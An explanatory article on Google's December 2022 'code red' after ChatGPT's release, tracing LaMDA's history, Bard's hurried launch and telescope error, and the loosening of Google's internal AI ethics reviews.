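# Google's December 2022 "code red" response to ChatGPT

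## What was the "code red", and why did ChatGPT alarm Google?

The "code red" was an internal alarm that Google's management reportedly raised in December 2022, within weeks of the release of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the San Francisco company OpenAI. Google runs the world's dominant search engine and worried that people would start asking a chatbot their questions instead. Over the following months, the company moved staff onto AI products, and on 21 March 2023 it opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Much of what is publicly known about the alarm comes from press reports based on leaked documents and unnamed employees. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has denied issuing it.

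OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Carpenter (2022) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* that it had more than a million users by 5 December. Users could ask it for lines of code, a college essay or an answer in the voice of a pirate.

Such a chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from a huge body of text by repeatedly guessing what comes next and slightly correcting its internal settings after each guess. To answer a question, the model produces a likely continuation of the conversation, one word or piece of a word at a time. This procedure does not check whether the answer is true, so the model can present a false statement as fact in the same fluent prose as a true one. Researchers call this a hallucination. The model can also reproduce the prejudice and abuse in the text it learned from.

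### Search advertising and the direct answer

A conventional search engine answers a query with a ranked list of links, and Google sells ad space among them. Advertisers bid to appear beside particular queries and generally pay when someone clicks. Search income is roughly the number of queries, times the ad clicks per query, times the price of a click. Digital advertising of all kinds made up more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, according to Grant and Metz's New York Times report, which made the code red public. A January 2023 follow-up in the Times, reprinted by the Deccan Herald, valued the search business alone at $149 billion.

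To keep the queries coming, Google paid $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. Alba and Nylen (2023), reporting from the trial in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, put that sum at the centre of the US Justice Department's antitrust case. The department argued at the trial that more queries give Google more opportunities to show ads, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

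Google would lose queries if people took their questions to ChatGPT, but building its own chatbot to keep them could reduce clicks, because someone who has just read a complete answer has little reason to follow a link, paid or unpaid. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a startup with similar technology, told Grant and Metz that if Google answered every query perfectly, "you won't click on any ads". Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who co-hosted the Hard Fork podcast episode *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), called this an innovator's dilemma, a term the business scholar Clayton Christensen coined for the position of an established company whose profits depend on what a new technology would replace.

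Google had been moving towards direct answers for years, so the dilemma was less stark than it sounds. Its search engine already used language models to pick out text that answered a question. Grant and Metz gave the example of someone searching for whether aestheticians stand a lot at work, to whom Google now showed a short description of the job. Pichai told Hard Fork that the new technology did not look like a zero-sum game, and pointed out that search had already adapted to the arrival of video.

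Three years later, the feared collapse had not come. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the judge in the antitrust case, wrote that chatbots were not yet close to replacing Google search but "may yet prove to be game changers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). Mehta also thought that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries Google now puts above its links, might have strengthened Google's position, and MLex reported from the ruling that US queries had risen by 1.5 to 2%. That autumn, Pichai (2025) told investors in *Q3 earnings call* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had had its first $100 billion quarter, double its quarterly revenue of five years before. Google had responded to ChatGPT by then, so these figures cannot show that the threat was empty, but they do show that an advertising company can offer direct answers and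 still grow, which was far from obvious in December 2022.

### Meena, LaMDA and the refused releases

Google already had the underlying technology. In 2017 its researchers developed the transformer, the neural-network design that the "T" in ChatGPT stands for. Pichai told the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that the usual story, in which Google invented the transformer and others made the product, is "a bit misunderstood". According to an account of the interview in PPC Land, a marketing news site, he said that Google's researchers had built the transformer to solve product problems such as translation and speech recognition, and that the company soon used it in search through two models, BERT and MUM. Those models helped the search engine interpret queries, but people outside the company could not converse with them.

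Google already had a chatbot, though. The main source for its history is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, available from Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The report draws on former employees, some of them named, and on unnamed people familiar with the work. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started a side project called Meena to imitate human conversation more closely than any earlier program had. By the time Google described Meena in a 2020 research paper, the team had trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation.

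The team wanted to release Meena, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its earlier model GPT-2. Google's leadership refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the company's AI principles, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020. A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had kept it from wider release for various reasons over the years.

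Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, joined the project. The team renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, and gave it more data and computing power. From 2020 Shazeer and De Freitas also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives stopped short of a public demonstration. Instead, in May 2021, Pichai presented two prerecorded conversations on stage in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane.

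Both men left at the end of that year and founded Character Technologies, whose software lets people chat with imitations of famous figures. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Journal that Pichai had asked the two to stay and keep working on LaMDA but had not promised to release it. Shazeer gave a reason consistent with that account in a video interview: "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

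LaMDA became famous in the summer of 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that it was sentient. He published a conversation in which LaMDA generated the claim that it had a "range of both feelings and emotions" (Fortune, 2023). Google fired Lemoine, saying his concerns had no merit and his disclosures broke its employment and data-security policies. In an interview that September, Pichai said LaMDA was "not sentient by any stretch of the imagination" (Robison, 2022).

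Lemoine also told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea once the sentience claims started causing controversy inside the company. This account comes only from Lemoine, whom Google had dismissed. At the conference, Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that would let a small number of people try LaMDA. So when ChatGPT appeared, some people outside Google had used LaMDA, but Google had no chatbot that was open to everyone.

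### Safety, reputation and revenue

Google has been fairly consistent in explaining why it held back. Alba and Nylen reported that Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search, testified in October 2023 that Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users because of problems with factuality and toxicity. In the 2026 interview, Pichai said that the internal version of LaMDA was "a lot more toxic", and that years of measuring search quality had perhaps left Google with a higher bar for what it would release. People who had used tools built on LaMDA also described defects, telling the Journal that some of the tools recommended restaurants that did not exist.

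Google's executives also spoke openly about the risk to its reputation. At a company-wide meeting in early December 2022, one of the most popular questions from employees was whether Google had missed an opportunity with ChatGPT, given how long it had had LaMDA. CNBC reported the answers on 13 December, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reproduces much of that report. Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, replied that the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because it faced far more "reputational risk". He said that factual accuracy mattered greatly for anything resembling search, and that bias, toxicity and safety were paramount elsewhere. Pichai said that Google had to be "bold and responsible" and had a lot planned for 2023. Gizmodo's summary of the CNBC story described the fear that a chatbot's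 mistakes could damage trust in the products people already relied on.

Current and former employees told the Journal that earlier controversies over AI had left Google's executives wary of what a public demonstration could do to the company's reputation and search advertising. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into praising Hitler. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the paper was not rigorous enough.

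The Justice Department offered a harsher explanation at the antitrust trial, arguing that Google was well ahead in generative AI but withheld it to protect its search monopoly. According to Alba and Nylen, the department's main evidence was that Google released AI tools so quickly after Microsoft acted that it must have been holding them back. Both parties had a stake in their explanations, since the department needed to show harm to consumers and Google needed an innocent reason for the delay.

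The speed of Google's response proves less than the department wanted. Google could have released a chatbot earlier, and no one at the company disputes that. But a company worried only about embarrassment would also have become more willing to release one after a rival had accustomed the public to chatbots that make things up. Google described something close to this when it told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for release, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Alba and Nylen cite no document in which an executive gives advertising revenue as the reason for shelving LaMDA.

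The safety explanation has better support but is still incomplete. Nemade's account places it in 2020, long before ChatGPT gave anyone a reason to make excuses. But when Roose asked in March 2023 how much of the delay was about safety and how much about the product, Pichai answered "It's tough to say", talked about how hard it is to make a product that people take to, and admitted that "you always wish you had done it". The later interviews make the decision sound more deliberate. The motives are also hard to separate, since a chatbot that invents restaurants is especially embarrassing for a company that sells advertising beside answers people trust.

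### What the New York Times reported on 21 December 2022

About two weeks after the staff meeting, Grant and Metz wrote that the release of ChatGPT had "led Google's management to declare a 'code red'", and compared this to pulling a fire alarm. They did not say which manager declared it or on what day. Later in the article, they wrote that Pichai had taken part in a series of meetings on AI strategy and had "upended the work of numerous groups" to respond to ChatGPT.

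Google reassigned teams from its research division, Trust and Safety (which deals with abuse of its products) and other departments to help develop and release AI prototypes and products. The reassignment was to last until a major conference that Google was expected to hold in May 2023. Google also told employees to build image generators like OpenAI's DALL-E.

The newspaper's evidence was a memo and an audio recording it had obtained. Grant and Metz cited both in the sentence about Pichai's meetings and the disrupted groups. They gave no source in the sentences about the code red and the reassigned teams. A reader may reasonably suppose that this information came from the same material, but the article does not establish that the words "code red" appear in the memo or the recording.

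Such a label would have fit Google's habits. The Star reported that the company ran an internal emergency called "Code Yellow" in 2019, which ended that March after engineering work that Raghavan, then head of advertising, praised as "heroic". Casey Newton, Roose's co-host on Hard Fork, said he understood that the 2022 alarm made many employees' promotions and bonuses depend on goals related to AI. He did not give a source.

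Google neither confirmed nor denied the alarm in its public reply. Spokesperson Lily Lin told the New York Times for its January follow-up that Google was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe" and looked forward to sharing more soon.

### Who declared it?

In December the newspaper had attributed the code red to Google's "management", but in that January follow-up it wrote that "Pichai declared a 'code red'". It gave no specific source for the change. It had seen a slide presentation and spoken to two people with knowledge of Google's plans, but it cited them for the next sentence, on the more than 20 products that Google intended to unveil in 2023.

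Newton asked Pichai about the claim on the 31 March 2023 episode of Hard Fork. Pichai laughed and said "I did not issue a code red", then repeated the denial twice. He also said that people at Google had "probably sent emails saying there is a code red" to get things done, and confirmed that he had asked teams to move with urgency.

This narrow denial contradicts the January wording but not the December wording, since a senior manager other than Pichai could have sent such an email. The reading that fits all three is that Pichai ordered the hurried change of priorities and someone else in management called it a code red. No published document shows who used the phrase first. Pichai had some reason to disown it, because "code red" suggests panic and the company wanted to be seen as careful, but nobody has produced an email or recording that disproves his denial.

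At the trial, the Justice Department described a "code red" mandate to put generative AI into all of Google's major products, and dated it to when Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and plans for its Bing search engine became public. But Grant and Metz had reported the alarm in December, before Microsoft announced the new Bing in February.

In October 2025 several outlets reported that Pichai had confirmed the story on stage at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. According to Telecomlive's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on the launch that made the company issue* (2025), Pichai described how ChatGPT forced Google to declare a code red. The Bridge Chronicle's *Sundar Pichai Confirms Google Was Developing ChatGPT-Style AI* also uses the phrase, while paraphrasing the talk. The longest direct quotations are in NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, and they don't include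 "code red". Pichai credited OpenAI with going first, and said that Google might have launched its own chatbot a few months later but that it "still had a lot of issues". He said of his reaction to ChatGPT, "I was excited because I knew the window had shifted".

The phrase is also missing from the quotations in Salesforce's own recap, *Dreamforce 2025 Live Blog* (2025). Unlike most coverage, City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* attributed the label to the press, writing that Pichai had confirmed intense pressure inside the company, "widely reported as a 'code red'". The published quotations therefore don't show Pichai retracting his 2023 denial, but the attribution to him has persisted. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in December 2025 because Google's Gemini was gaining ground, the headline of *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s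 Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) added that ChatGPT had caused Pichai "to do the same" three years earlier.

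## How did Google get from the alarm to Bard in under four months?

Google opened Bard 111 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, close to the schedule it had set itself. WIRED reported in 2025, citing current and former employees, that in December 2022 Google gave Sissie Hsiao, a vice president, 100 days to build a rival. She drafted roughly 100 people from other teams, and Google moved computing power to the project.

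CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023) quotes an internal message telling staff that the LaMDA team's work on a response to ChatGPT "takes precedence over other projects" in the short term. The message also told some employees to stop going to certain unrelated meetings.

### The founders, the layoffs and Apprentice Bard

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google and gave up their daily roles in 2019, came back to help that December. They held several meetings with executives at Pichai's invitation, approved plans and pitched ideas for putting chatbot features into search, according to a January New York Times report that the Deccan Herald reprinted. The report cited two people who knew about the meetings. One person said the founders' visits had until then mostly concerned Alphabet's experimental side businesses.

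Pichai later confirmed the meetings but made them sound more routine. He told Hard Fork that both men were active board members, that he had had "a few meetings with them", and that Brin had been "hanging out with our engineers for a while now".

On 20 January 2023, with the project under way, Google announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 6% of its workforce. In his email to staff, published as *A difficult decision to set us up for the future*, Pichai wrote that the company had "hired for a different economic reality than the one we face today". He also mentioned AI, and wrote that constraint in some areas would let Google "bet big on others". The hiring boom of the previous two years is enough to explain the cuts, and the email doesn't present them as a way to pay for the chatbot. But employees learned of the cuts and the chatbot within the same few weeks, and many came to see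 both as signs of hasty management.

By the end of January, some employees were testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard, which ran on LaMDA. According to CNBC, the chatbot replaced Meena, which Google had launched internally and then dropped. Testers typed in a question, got a written answer and gave feedback. Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Apprentice Bard could include recent events in its answers.

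Google's teams also compared LaMDA with ChatGPT. In one riddle, three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the children's fathers walk in. LaMDA correctly counted seven people, while ChatGPT counted five. But according to a note in the same internal comparison, ChatGPT's answers would get it hired as a junior programmer at Google (level L3).

Google staff circulated an Apprentice Bard answer that should have worried them more than it apparently did. When a tester asked whether Google would lay off more people, the chatbot replied that this was unlikely, partly because the share price had risen by 70% since January 2022. The shares had lost about 40% of their value during 2022, according to Coulter and Bensinger's Reuters article *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. So before it advertised Bard, Google had an example of the chatbot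 confidently inventing a fact that anyone could check.

### A small model and an "experiment"

Google made the deadline easier to meet by choosing a small model. Pichai (2023) wrote in the February announcement, *An important next step on our AI journey*, that Bard would start with a "lightweight" version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power. A language model runs a new calculation for each word it produces, and a model with fewer internal settings needs less computing power for each calculation. Pichai's stated reason for the choice was that Google could serve more people and so get more feedback. The smaller model also gave weaker answers.

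After the public had tried Bard, Pichai gave caution as a second reason for not releasing a stronger model. He told Hard Fork that he had wanted to wait until Google was sure it could "handle it well". The two reasons are compatible, but only the first appears in the original announcement. He gave the second while explaining a lukewarm reception, when it was the more flattering of the two.

Google also called Bard an "experiment" in February and repeated the word in almost everything it published about the product. It had held back LaMDA for fear that a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in search. The label helped with this problem by distinguishing Bard from search, the place to find facts, so that Bard could make mistakes without discrediting search.

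Employees doubted that users would treat Bard as separate from search. At a company-wide meeting on 2 March, one asked why the first big application of a technology that is bad at facts should be search, "which at its heart is about finding true information". Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, answered that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative companion, then conceded that "we can't stop users from trying to use it like search". Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, reported the exchange from an audio recording that CNBC obtained.

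Elias called the answer an apparent pivot, with good reason. In the February post, Pichai had written that Google would bring its latest AI into its products "starting with Search", and Raghavan had then presented Bard at a search event. Google seems to have separated Bard from Search more firmly after the announcement went badly.

### One day before Microsoft

Pichai announced Bard on Monday 6 February. At first only "trusted testers" outside the company could use it, but he promised wider access "in the coming weeks". The next day, at its headquarters in Redmond, Microsoft showed reporters a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. On Wednesday Google held its own event in Paris.

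CNBC (2023) described the Monday post as Google getting ahead of Microsoft, but Pichai told the March staff meeting that once the company had decided to let outsiders test Bard, "things could leak and it was important we positioned it". That is a sensible reason to announce Bard before outsiders tested it, but it doesn't explain why the testing had to begin that week. Krawczyk told the same meeting that Bard "has not launched" and that the announcement had coincided with an event about search. No published document settles whether Microsoft's plans fixed the date, but the order of events makes it hard to believe that they played no part.

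Google was trying to take the initiative, but its announcement had little substance. Microsoft had already released a version of the new Bing to the public, while Google had a blog post, a few slides and a short animation. One presenter in Paris forgot the phone needed for the demonstration.

### The telescope error

The animation appeared in Pichai's post and in an advertisement on Google's Twitter account. In it, a user asks Bard which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Bard's answer is a short list, and one item on it credits Webb with "the very first pictures" of a planet beyond the solar system.

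This is wrong by about 17 years. The Webb telescope launched in 2021, but the picture in NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010), which NASA identifies as the first direct image of such a planet, dates from 2004. Astronomers took it with the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile. At first they could not rule out that the faint red speck beside a brown dwarf (an object too small to shine as a star) was an unrelated background object. They photographed the pair again in February and March 2005 and found that the two had moved across the sky together, which meant that gravity bound them to each other. The observatory announced the result in *Yes, it is the Image of an Exoplanet* (2005).

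Bard probably got its claim from a September 2022 NASA blog post. NASA (2022) wrote in the opening sentence that "for the first time" astronomers had used Webb to photograph a planet beyond our solar system directly. The headline makes clear that this was a first for Webb, but a reader who takes "for the first time" to describe the photograph rather than the telescope would make Bard's mistake. The rest of the post rules out that reading, since it mentions earlier pictures by the Hubble telescope and by the Very Large Telescope, which had already photographed the same planet.

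Pichai had written that Bard drew on information from the web, so Bard may have had access to this page or a copy of it. The explanation is still only a good guess, because Google has not published a record of how Bard produced the answer.

The approval of the example is harder to excuse than the chatbot's error. The people who approved it had only one short answer to check for the advertisement, they knew that false statements were the product's main weakness, and a Google search would have revealed the mistake. The animation also appeared in the announcement published under chief executive Pichai's name, so whoever prepared that announcement missed the mistake too.

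Reuters reported the error on Wednesday 8 February, shortly before the Paris event began, and says it was the first to point it out. People on Twitter were also correcting it, and more than a million people had viewed the advertisement by the time Reuters wrote its story. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the mistake showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. This means Google advertised Bard's answers before its outside testing programme had properly started, which it may not have intended to admit.

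### What the share price can show

Alphabet's shares had closed at $108 on Tuesday, according to Bove's *A robot’s $100 billion error* (2023). On Wednesday they fell by as much as 9%, taking about $100 billion off the company's market value. The low of $98.04, recorded in Lifeboat Foundation's *Alphabet slides 9% after a report the tech titan’s ad*, was the lowest price since 31 January. The shares had risen 15% since the start of the year.

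Accounts differ on how long the fall lasted. Olson (2023), in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, wrote for NPR that it balanced out by the end of the day. Coulter and Bensinger reported for Reuters that the shares were roughly flat in after-hours trading, so they had stopped falling but had not recovered. That Friday, CNBC reported a drop of more than 9% over the week, which fits the Reuters account.

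A sharp one-day fall on heavy trading is decent evidence that investors learned something that lowered their view of a company's prospects, but it can't show what they learned if several pieces of news arrived together, as they did here. Investors found out about the telescope error and watched a presentation in Paris that gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of search. The day before, Microsoft had shown a rival product that people could already use, and its shares rose by about 3% on the Wednesday. Reuters published its story about the error so close to the start of Google's event that it would be hard to separate their effects even with minute-by-minute prices.

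Headlines that said the mistake cost $100 billion were therefore exaggerated. The error itself, about who photographed a planet in 2004, probably didn't matter to investors, but what it suggested about Google may well have. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google had been "scrambling" to catch up and had rushed the announcement as a result.

### Staff memes and 80,000 testers

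Google employees made much the same complaint on Memegen, the company's internal message board for jokes. CNBC saw popular posts that called the launch and the January layoffs "rushed, botched, and myopic" and said that Pichai and the leadership deserved the lowest performance rating. Another read, "Rushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market’s fear about us". Upvotes on a joke board don't show what most employees thought, but the criticism came up again at the March meeting, where a top-rated comment described the launch of AI products as "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai laughed, said he disagreed with the premise, and pointed to how long Google had worked on AI.

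By then he had put the same employees to work on the product. On the day of the announcement he told them in a memo, which CNBC reported and Slashdot excerpted, that the company would be "enlisting every Googler" the following week for a "dogfood", the industry term for staff using their own unfinished product. He asked each employee to spend two to four hours on it.

Employees also rewrote Bard's bad answers to give the model better examples to learn from. Goodwin's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot* lists the instructions Raghavan sent them. Answers should be polite, casual and neutral in their opinions, and they should not describe Bard as a person or imply that it had emotions. If an answer was hateful or gave legal, medical or financial advice, staff were to give it a thumbs-down rather than rewrite it.

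About 80,000 employees helped test Bard, according to the memo Pichai sent on 21 March, which CNBC (2023) published in full. That is around two-fifths of the workforce, going by the percentage Google gave for the layoffs. If each of them spent the minimum of two hours, Bard received 160,000 hours of testing in a few weeks, more than any startup could have managed. Another 10,000 trusted testers also tried it. These figures come from Google and measure effort, not how many faults the testers found or how many Google fixed before the release.

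### The opening on 21 March

On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model than the one ChatGPT had used in December. The new Bing turned out to have been using GPT-4 all along. A week after the release, Google let people in the United States and Britain sign up for Bard.

The announcement shows that the company had learned from February. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) called Bard an "early experiment" and pointed out an error in its own example, in which Bard gave the wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant when asked for easy indoor plants. Users would often see several drafts of an answer, and a "Google it" button opened search in a new tab. Google also capped the length of conversations to keep them on topic. In a memo to staff the same day, Pichai wrote that people would surprise the company and that "Things will go wrong".

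Alphabet's shares were up almost 4% by the middle of that day, though neither this rise nor February's fall was a good measure of Bard's quality. Users were less enthusiastic, and on the first day Search Engine Roundtable (2023) collected complaints that Bard hardly ever linked to its sources, which was strange for a search company's product. Bard also could not yet help with programming, which Pichai said many people were asking it to do.

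Ten days after the opening, Roose told Hard Fork listeners that the public reaction had been "pretty lukewarm", and Newton said that many people who compared Bard with ChatGPT doubted it was as good. Pichai did not dispute this, saying "I feel like we took a souped-up Civic" and "put it in a race with more powerful cars". He said he was surprised by how well Bard did on many kinds of question, and promised to move it within days to one of Google's more capable models, from the PaLM family.

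## Did the rush weaken Google's checks on releases?

Google loosened its checks after ChatGPT appeared, at least for products it called experiments. The best evidence is a company slide presentation and a recording of Jen Gennai, who ran the ethics reviews. Google says it kept reviewing its AI products and that it reviewed far more of them in 2023 than before. But reviews matter much less if they can't stop a launch, and in March 2023 two reviewers tried and failed to stop Bard.

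### The system before ChatGPT

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used the company's algorithms to analyse drone footage. The principles, reprinted in Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), set seven objectives, including safety, privacy and avoiding unfair bias. They also list four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, one of which is weapons.

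Gennai's team, the Responsible Innovation group, checked products against these principles. WIRED's 2025 history of the period describes about a dozen people who would spend months testing a product. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024), also in WIRED, put the group at about 30 people when Google broke it up.

A product team could ask the group for a review before launch. Reviewers weighed the severity of each possible harm against its likelihood and frequency, and also considered the harm of not launching, for example if a medical tool never reached patients. According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, which describes the process in 2022, they could approve the product, approve it with conditions or refuse. If a new application might affect several product areas, the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior research, product and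 business leaders, made the decision.

These reviews held products back. When Google built Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions, reviewers worried about deepfakes and stereotypes, and at first Google stopped even its own testers from generating people. It later let them generate people without photorealistic faces but did not release the model, partly because Imagen tended to give people lighter skin. LaMDA went through eleven reviews while Google kept it from general release. About four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, said in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune that letting people mass-produce AI-generated material without controls would not be responsible "at this stage".

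But most teams did not have to ask for an ethics review. Dave contrasts this with privacy reviews, which every project had to pass. Two employees told Bloomberg in April 2023 that ethics reviews were still "almost entirely voluntary", except for research papers, Google's cloud business and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that some teams did seek reviews. He gave the example of YouTube, which heard from customers when something went wrong.

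Google moved the review group into its compliance office in 2022, presenting the change as a step towards more centralised oversight. Even before the code red, some members feared that they would end up protecting Google more than its users. The review system that the code red disrupted allowed reviewers to reject projects, but it depended heavily on teams volunteering for review.

### Green Lane and the lower bar

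The Advanced Technology Review Council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release to discuss Google's AI projects, according to the slide presentation behind a New York Times report of 20 January 2023. The Deccan Herald reprinted part of that report. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer and a council member, told the council's executives at a meeting around this time to fast-track AI projects and said that Pichai was pushing hard for releases.

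The account of Walker's instruction comes from Gennai, who attended the meeting and described it to her staff in a recording that the New York Times reviewed. The newspaper's April 2023 report, republished by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, quotes her version of his message: "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She added that some executives had said they would maintain safety standards. This is one person's recollection, but she was speaking privately to her own team and had little reason to exaggerate the pressure.

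According to the slide presentation, Google had set up a fast-track process called Green Lane, which pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. Google also planned to find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". Altman was a competitor, but his reading seems right because the plan was meant to speed up approvals.

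Self-review is probably the most consequential of these changes. A team that has worked on a product for months wants to release it, and at Google its members may also want to be promoted for it. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, a former high-level employee said that "you have to launch and you have to land" to get promoted, where landing means the public release goes smoothly. Outside reviewers are valuable mainly because they don't share these incentives.

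Google planned to relax its standards less for search than for other products. Its priorities for the search engine with chatbot features that it wanted to demonstrate in 2023 were getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them, for instance by blocking certain words. Google later insisted that Bard was "not search", which would have put the chatbot under the looser standard, but none of the reports establishes which standard Google applied to it.

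On 11 January, nine days before the Times reported on the slides, Google had published a more reassuring account co-written by Marian Croak, who led its responsible AI research. In *Responsible AI*, Croak and Gennai (2023) called defining and minimising AI risks "especially urgent in 2023" and wrote that strong governance was needed to find those risks before launch. They did not mention Green Lane.

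A month earlier, Gennai had told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of the Bloomberg report, quotes her telling the December meeting that the score for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might not have to reach 99%. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she said. Products still had to score 100% on child safety.

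Google has not published how it calculated the score, and Gennai was suggesting a threshold rather than announcing one, so the figures do not mean that Google accepted biased answers 15 or 20% of the time. But the Washington Post found a similar change in May 2023. Its article *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reported that Google had lowered the bar for releasing experimental AI tools to smaller groups and had developed new measures for areas such as fairness.

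Employees disagreed about whether the new standards were good. Google had circulated a list of about 20 policy priorities for Bard, and one employee called the list "reasonably clear and relatively robust". Others already had little faith in the scores, and thought the public would gain more if Google documented its training data or let outside experts examine the model.

Reviews also got quicker. Victor reported in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers urged staff to work at "Bard speed", and that the legal review of a new feature could start and end in a day. A fast review can still be good if the feature is small. The months of testing that the Responsible Innovation group had once done were harder to shorten safely, because testers need time to discover what people will do with a chatbot.

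Most of the sources for these reports are unnamed. The New York Times cited 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft together, Bloomberg cited 18 from Google and the Washington Post 11, while WIRED spoke to more than 50 for its 2025 history. These counts can't be added together, because the same person may have spoken to several reporters. People who are unhappy with an employer are also more likely to talk. The slides and the recording are stronger evidence, and they support the central claim that Google wanted faster approvals and would accept more risk to get them.

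### The altered evaluation of Bard

Some employees tried to stop Bard's launch before the formal review ended. In February 2023, one wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Bloomberg reported that nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and that many agreed Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

In March two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release because they believed it was not ready, despite its safeguards. The team had already documented its worries that chatbots could produce false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people organise mass harassment online. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

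Gennai did not deny changing the document. She told the newspaper that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks and harms. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had passed the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

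The two accounts could both be true, since someone can add risks to a list while making each one sound milder. Nobody has published the two versions of the document. What the senior leaders saw matters more. By Gennai's own account, she gave them the analysis with her changes. Unless they learned of the recommendation another way, they approved Bard without knowing that the two people who had examined it most closely for harm wanted it stopped.

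In 2025 Google told WIRED that no team with a role in approving or blocking launches had advised against this one. This is consistent with the earlier reports only if the two reviewers did not count as having such a role. Gennai had said that reviewers had no such role in experiments.

Google's descriptions of the process only partly support that definition. In *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page Google summary, reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" an application, unless it might affect several products, in which case senior executives decide. The 2022 progress update describes a smaller role for reviewers, who provide "launch guidance". Google could reasonably have referred Bard to the executives under either description. But neither includes an exception requiring reviewers to withhold their recommendation on an experiment. Google had also put AI Test Kitchen, its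 earlier experimental app for trying LaMDA, through multiple reviews.

Fox Business later published a harsher account from the former high-level employee, who dismissed Gennai's explanation with an expletive and said the company had refused a closer look at Bard's data because it was "losing to ChatGPT". A Google spokesperson replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and misrepresented how the company launches AI products. The central story matches the earlier reports, but this person could have been one of their sources, so the account may not be independent confirmation.

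Bard's reviewers had some effect. Google told the New York Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of internal debates. Tests showed that people could mistake Bard for a human, so Google limited Bard's use of personal pronouns and its claims to be human. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Others said that managers had told the staff responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of the new AI tools or try to kill them.

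### Dangerous answers and actual injuries

The most alarming examples come from staff tests before the launch. One employee wrote that Bard, when asked how to land a plane, regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". Bloomberg saw screenshots of these discussions, so there is little doubt that employees wrote the comments, but nobody followed the advice.

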